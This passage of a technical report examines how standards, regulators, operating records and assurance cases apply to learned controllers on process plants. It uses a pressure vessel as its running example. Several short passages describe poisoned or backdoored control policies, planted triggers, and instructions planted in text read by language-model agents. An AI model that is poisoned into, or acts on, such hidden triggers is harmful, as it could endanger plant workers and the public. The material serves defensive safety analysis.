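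The accident lessons also come from designs that changed little for years, whereas a learned policy may change every few months, and each change weakens the evidence from its past performance. If failures occur at random λ times a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ = 3 ÷ T. Four years without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above 0.75 a year. Three months rule out only a rate above 12 a year. Demonstrating the vessel's modest figure of one control failure in ten years would take 30 years without a failure. An owner who retrains every three months can carry over some confidence if the new version behaves like the old one in tests, but must justify doing so.

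Many plants may also run the same model. Suppose 50 sites use one vendor's model and each loses control once in 50 years on average. If the failures were independent, about one site would fail in a typical year, and the others could learn from it. If a faulty update reached them all, 50 sites could fail in the same week. The long-run average rate would be the same, but there would be far fewer specialists and spare parts for each site. The Therac-25 accidents were closer to independent failures. Eleven machines had the same software, but its faults appeared only after particular actions by an operator, so the overdoses occurred one at a time over a year and a half. An attacker, however, can choose when every site fails. The NRC's policy covers shared failures within a plant, but none of its four points addresses the loss of many plants at once.

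Accident records are also much better than records of attacks. A crash leaves wreckage and usually triggers an official inquiry with legal powers. Somasundaram says that when a plant catches an intruder before production stops, it often records this as a non-event. We can therefore learn a good deal from the five cases above about how protection fails, but almost nothing about how often someone will attack it. The cases also leave out the flights and shifts on which automation prevented an accident, so they can't show that a plant would be safer without automation.

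Unlike an aircraft in flight, most process equipment also has a safe state that a simple trip can reach without human help. Flight 447 could not stop in mid-air, so someone had to fly it. A plant that preserves the option to trip depends less on a rapid human takeover than an airline does.

One reply to these objections is that rules on independence and change control apply whatever the cause of a failure. A working overfill switch would have stopped the petrol at Buncefield whether the gauge had stuck or an intruder had frozen its reading. The NRC reached its 1993 policy without knowing how often software faults would occur. It assumed that the software had failed and asked what would still work. It makes sense to ask the same question about a learned control policy that someone has poisoned, retrained badly or misunderstood.

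The reply works only if the controllers are independent in how they can be accessed as well as in how they fail, because two controllers of different design may still accept the same stolen password. The NRC's guidance is mainly about hidden design defects, and its reviewers examine security features in these applications only to check that they do not make the safety system less reliable. But the NRC also wants no electronic path for unauthorised access to safety systems, and lists a one-way hardware link as an acceptable way to prevent such access.

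Change control also helps against both mistakes and attacks, but it doesn't catch everything. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but a safety document sent to the FAA still gave the smaller figure. A rule requiring a repeat hazard review before anyone increases an automatic function's authority would have caught this. On the vessel, the same rule would catch an engineer who raised the policy's heating limit from 60% to 80%. It would also expose an intruder who did so, provided that staff compared the running system with a record the intruder could not edit. It would not stop a malicious change inside an approved update, so the vessel still needs a trip that works when the policy, its filter and its paperwork are all wrong.

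## How standards and regulators treat learned controllers

Standards committees wrote most of the rules that apply to learned controllers before such controllers ran in working plants. The rules cover the trip (the automatic safety shutdown) in detail but the controller beside it only lightly. Newer texts deal with machine learning directly, but most are drafts or non-binding guidance.

### What IEC 61508 expects of software

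IEC 61508 treats software faults as design mistakes, so most of its software rules concern how people develop a program. For the example vessel's trip, an engineer first writes a requirement that the shut-off valve close when the pressure reaches 14 bar. A programmer then writes the code, and a tester tries readings on either side of 14 bar. Written records link the requirement, the code and the test, so an assessor can trace any line of code to the requirement behind it and any requirement to the test that covers it.

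An engineer can still write a requirement for a learned policy, such as keeping the pressure between 9.5 and 10.5 bar, and test whether the policy meets it. But no particular weight in the network implements that requirement, so an assessor cannot trace the requirement to its implementation. The reward is the closest thing to a specification, but it scores outcomes and does not specify what the controller must do in each condition.

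The standard also requires engineers to analyse what else a change could affect before they modify a safety program, and they then repeat the relevant tests. Lowering the trip limit from 14 to 13.5 bar affects little else, but retraining a policy may change most of its parameters, so engineers cannot assume that any earlier test result still holds. The 2010 edition's table of software techniques marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, though that entry is older than today's neural networks and does not concern process control.

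A plant can still use a learned policy for normal control, because IEC 61508 applies to equipment that performs safety functions. IEC 61511 limits how reliable the owner may assume an ordinary control system to be. Unless the system meets the standard, the owner must assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year. The vessel's figure of one control failure in ten years is just above that minimum, so the owner could replace the PID controller with a learned one and leave the figure in the hazard study unchanged. But such figures come from long experience with conventional loops, and the owner would need separate evidence that the learned policy is as reliable.

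### How ISO and IEC classify AI by its role

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three ways AI can be involved in safety. The table gives examples for the vessel.

| Role of the AI | Example on the vessel | What the safety argument depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a safety function | A neural network decides when to close the shut-off valve | The network |
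| Controls equipment that a conventional safety function protects | A learned policy moves the steam valve, and an ordinary trip acts at 14 bar | The trip |
| Helps engineers design a safety function | A learned simulator predicts how fast the pressure rises, and engineers use the result to design the trip | The engineers' checks on the simulator |

The learned controller at ENEOS Materials belongs in the middle row. Its role is the easiest to justify because the engineers do not have to explain the network's behaviour as long as the trip works without it.

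One piece of software can have more than one role. For example, engineers can use the same simulator for both the learned policy and the safety trip. A list of every AI system and its role in safety could show this link, which a network diagram would not.

TR 5469 describes methods and risk factors but sets no requirements that a certifier could check. Its successor is a technical specification, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, TS 22440 covers the same three roles, adds the use of AI to verify safety functions, and includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so vendors that follow the draft are using a text that can still change.

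### Zones, conduits and the dispute over embedded AI

The security standard IEC 62443 asks owners to divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. The connections between zones are called conduits, and the owner decides what each one may carry. For the vessel with a learned controller, the list might look like this:

| From | To | Permitted traffic |
|---|---|---|
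| Control zone | AI computer | Pressure readings |
| AI computer | Control zone | Steam valve commands from 0 to 60% |
| Safety zone | Control zone | Trip status, read-only |
| AI computer | Safety zone | None |
| Vendor | AI computer | A new policy version, through a connection that staff open for each update |

In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues that plants following IEC 62443 should have little risk from AI embedded in industrial products. His reason is that a zone's boundary blocks any communication the owner has not explicitly allowed. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation likewise says that AI does not fundamentally change how companies should manage cybersecurity.

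Two employees of companies that sell security products recommend additional measures. Sean Tufts of Claroty points out that the designers of older control systems did not have modern AI components in mind. He advises companies to control access to models, validate models and plug-ins from other suppliers before installing them, and watch for unexpected behaviour in AI-enabled systems. Mike Carr of Xona Systems would go further by denying AI tools direct access to production equipment and having a person approve any change they recommend. This would rule out closed-loop control by AI.

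Food Engineering also cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. Of those, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. Reynolds could reasonably argue that these companies had neglected ordinary precautions, and Tufts could argue that they had not extended those precautions to AI. The breaches were in business systems, so they provide little evidence about plants.

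Reynolds's argument is strong for connections that a plant does not need. If a software update gave the vessel's AI computer a new feature that contacted an outside server, the firewall would block the connection. But a closed-loop controller needs a conduit to carry commands to the valve. The Eurasia Review opinion article *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* warns that attackers can use permitted paths like this one. A poisoned policy that opened the steam valve to 60% at 12.9 bar would send a permitted command through that conduit.

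IEC 62443 can limit who reaches the controller and what the controller can reach, but it gives no method for deciding whether a 60% opening is safe at that pressure. The model validation Tufts asks for would help only if it tested how models behave in the process as well as where they came from. Much of what he asks for extends existing security practice, whereas errors in the learned policy are a matter for functional safety.

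### The December 2025 guidance and closed-loop control

The most direct official advice on AI in plants comes from CISA and its eight partner agencies, which represent seven countries in all. They tell owners to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need. If the owner still chooses AI, four of their recommendations bear directly on learned controllers:

- Keep a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual operation, and set the thresholds at which it takes over.
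- Limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.
- Push data out of the OT network to the AI system, so that the AI system has no lasting access into the network.
- Do not let large language models make safety decisions, which the agencies say they "almost certainly should not" do, because these models can produce plausible but false information.

ENEOS Materials meets the recommendation on failsafes, since its operators can stop the policy and move the valves by hand. Whether it meets the one on human involvement is less clear, because operators supervise the policy but do not approve each command. NSA (2025), one of the partner agencies, summarised the advice as putting a human in the loop for critical decisions, which is looser than the full guidance. Under NSA's version, a small routine adjustment to a steam valve might need no approval.

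The agencies worry that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice. This is a good reason to have an operator approve each command on a slow process. On the example vessel, an operator has so little time that a limit on the valve and an independent trip would protect better than approval.

Closed-loop control also conflicts with a strict one-way flow of data, because commands have to return to the plant. Yokogawa's policies run on site, which reduces the conflict because the plant can send training data out and needs an inward connection only to install a new version. Google's cloud-based control of data-centre cooling is much further from the agencies' preference.

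The guidance gives little practical detail on controllers of this kind. Its monitoring example is a system that predicts when equipment needs maintenance and can only read plant data. For the level where controllers run, it mentions models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state, but not models that continuously optimise a process.

The agencies also recommend regularly updating models with new plant data to make them more precise. On the vessel, an update could correct for scale buildup on the heater, but it would also replace a tested policy with an untested one. An owner can follow both this advice and IEC 61508's approach to change by collecting data continuously and installing a new version only when the improvement justifies repeating the tests.

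The advice on language models matters most for the new control-room agents. An agent that summarises maintenance records does not make safety decisions, but it would if it took over the response to the vessel's 12-bar alarm and the owner counted that response as a protection layer. Language models have improved greatly since December 2025, so the agencies' concern about false information may now matter less. But an assessor still cannot trace a safety requirement through such a model, and an intruder can still plant instructions in the text it reads.

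Some of the most useful advice from CISA and its partners concerns purchasing. They want vendors to disclose which AI features a product contains and where the models run, and to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Buyers should also ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, and under what conditions the operator can switch off its AI features. Each AI system should have its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its commands from a person's.

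The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mainly suit IT and that explanation tools may not be adequate for OT. All of the guidance is voluntary.

### What binds American plants

NIST is revising the security guide that many plants use. In January, Jamison (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update* that NIST was considering guidance on AI and machine learning. NIST published the first public draft of the fourth revision, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), on 21 September and accepted comments until 30 November. Its announcement listed new material on subjects including water systems, building automation, network monitoring and zero trust, but did not mention AI. The 2023 edition remains the final version until NIST completes the revision.

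Zero trust means checking every user, device and message on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside the network. NSA published guidance on zero trust for OT in October 2026, mainly for national security systems and the defence industry. According to Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the agency warned that AI brings new risks and points of attack into OT. On the vessel, zero trust could confirm that a command came from the AI computer, but the command could still be bad.

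An industry coalition says in a report that the US government has not set binding minimum practices even for its own agencies' OT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. In October 2026, the coalition asked CISA to issue a binding directive for civilian agencies. Private plants would not have to follow it, though the coalition expects it would influence them. A week earlier, the Government Accountability Office had found that only 7 of the 22 civilian agencies it reviewed had fully met a September 2024 deadline to inventory their networked OT and similar devices. An agency without a complete inventory cannot know which of its controllers contain AI. Cybersecurity guidance is generally voluntary, but nuclear plants and the high-voltage grid have mandatory rules.

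### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems have not yet started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them just before they were due. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Both dates are fixed, so a further delay in technical standards would not move them.

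The infrastructure category is narrow. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The AI must also be a safety component, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* stresses that a system must meet all the conditions. A synthetic rubber plant is not on the list, however dangerous its materials, though other EU laws on major accidents and network security may apply to it.

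The definition of a safety component is less clear. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The Commission published the drafts in May 2026, before the Omnibus changed the definition.

The Omnibus narrows the purpose-based route. Its seventh recital leaves the provider to determine the system's intended purpose, and excludes systems meant solely for functions such as performance optimisation or automation. A provider could therefore argue that a learned policy that saves steam has no safety function. The recital does not cover the case where such a policy's failure could endanger people. A recital in the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that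 protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. That description fits a pressure monitor better than a controller.

| System | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Learned controller on a rubber plant's distillation column | Outside the critical infrastructure category |
| Learned controller that saves fuel at a district heating plant | In a listed sector, but the provider can argue that its purpose is optimisation |
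| Model that monitors a water main and closes a valve to prevent a burst | Safety component, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component in a factory machine | Machinery rules, which will include AI requirements from 2 August 2028 |

The last row reflects another change in the Omnibus. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the separate rules on machinery.

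Like IEC 61508, the legal test focuses on equipment whose purpose is safety. Both are weak on learned controllers, because a controller can increase the demands on the safety trip, or share parts with it, whatever purpose its provider declares.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep detailed technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment and register the system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that a company that substantially modifies such a system can take on the provider's duties, which could affect a plant that retrains a vendor's controller. The Act exempts changes that the provider of a learning system planned and documented at the original assessment, so a vendor has good reason to describe future retraining then.

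The Act covers high-risk systems in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems that public authorities use. An owner who installed a policy in 2026 and retrained it in 2028 would need to decide whether the retraining was a significant change. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that will give providers who follow them a presumption of compliance, but in May 2026 only three were available as drafts for public comment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

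| Text | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 61511 and 62443 | Published standards | Plants whose regulators, national laws or contracts require them |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Part 3 | Committee draft in April 2026 | Nobody |
| CISA and partners' guidance on AI in OT | Published in December 2025 | Nobody |
| NIST's OT guide, fourth revision | Draft; comments closed on 30 November 2026 | Nobody |
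| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | In force; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | Providers and users of AI safety components in the listed sectors |
| European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI | Drafts published in May 2026 | Nobody |

### What operating experience can prove

Where no standard covers how to approve a learned controller, an owner could rely on a record of safe operation, but the record would have to be long. By the 3 ÷ T rule, four years without a failure support only a claim of less than 0.75 failures a year, and a claim of less than 0.1 takes 30 failure-free years. If a single failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the claim of less than 0.1 takes 47 years.

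For functions that operate continuously, IEC 61508 limits the rate of dangerous failures. The limit for SIL 1 is one per 100,000 hours, and a controller that had to meet it would need 34 years of failure-free operation to demonstrate compliance. The limit for SIL 2 is ten times stricter and would take about 340 years to demonstrate.

Four years without a failure is still some evidence that a controller is reliable. A controller that fails 0.1 times a year on average has a 67% chance of running for four years without a failure, compared with 14% for one that fails 0.5 times a year. If the owner initially considered the two rates equally likely, the clean record makes the lower rate about five times as likely as the higher. The record makes a very poor controller unlikely, but it cannot distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

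The owner could collect evidence faster by combining records from several plants. In principle, 30 plants running the same policy for one year would provide as much experience as one plant running it for 30 years. But the policy, equipment and operating conditions would have to be alike across the plants, and a policy tuned to each site's column may not count as the same controller.

A retrained policy also starts with little record of its own. The formula cannot cover attacks either, because it assumes that failures happen at random at a constant rate, while an intruder could wait until the first day of the fifth year to set off a planted trigger.

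Testing the safety filter separately can avoid some of the wait. Suppose the filter on the vessel corrected 12 dangerous commands in four years, or 3 a year. For the policy and filter together to lose control no more than 0.1 times a year, the filter may miss at most one dangerous command in 30. Engineers could send the filter 90 dangerous commands on a test system. If it stopped them all, the engineers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 30.

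That test might take days instead of decades. It would be useful only if the 90 commands resembled those the policy produces, in the conditions that lead to them. If a sensor that reads 1 bar low caused most of the dangerous commands, a test with correct readings would make the filter look better than it is. The count of 12 is also uncertain, so the owner should allow for a higher true rate.

### What an assurance case has to add

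An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It can combine operating records with tests, design analysis and security reviews, none of which would be enough alone. For the vessel, the overall claim might be that the learned controller keeps the expected burst frequency at or below 1 in 100,000 a year. The owner would have to support several narrower claims:

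| Claim | Evidence | What would require a new review |
|---|---|---|
| The policy and filter lose control no more than once in ten years | Records for this version, a count of the filter's corrections, and tests with dangerous commands | Retraining, a new heater or a different liquid |
| The trip works whatever the policy does | Its own sensor, logic, valve and workstation, and a heating rate measured on the vessel | Any new shared connection, tool or simulator |
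| The policy in service is the approved one | A checksum that staff compare with a record kept off the network | An update outside the approved procedure |
| An intruder who controls the AI computer cannot disable the trip | A test in which engineers take over that computer and try to reach the safety zone | A new conduit or a change to the firewall |
| Operators can run the vessel without the policy | Regular shifts under manual control | New staff who have not practised |

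The claim about the intruder does not depend on how often attacks happen, because the engineers assume that someone has taken over the AI computer and test what that person could do. They should include the worst commands the policy is allowed to send, such as holding the steam valve open at 60%, and check that the trip and relief valve can handle them. They also need to consider an intruder who takes over the engineering workstation, since that person could bypass the AI computer.

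An assurance case can also give false comfort, because the people who write it usually want approval. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the loss. Those responsible had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, partly because it had flown for decades. The owner of a plant that has run well for several years under a learned controller could make the same mistake. To reduce that risk, the owner can give the case to a reviewer who did not build the controller, has access to the plant and its records, and can refuse approval.
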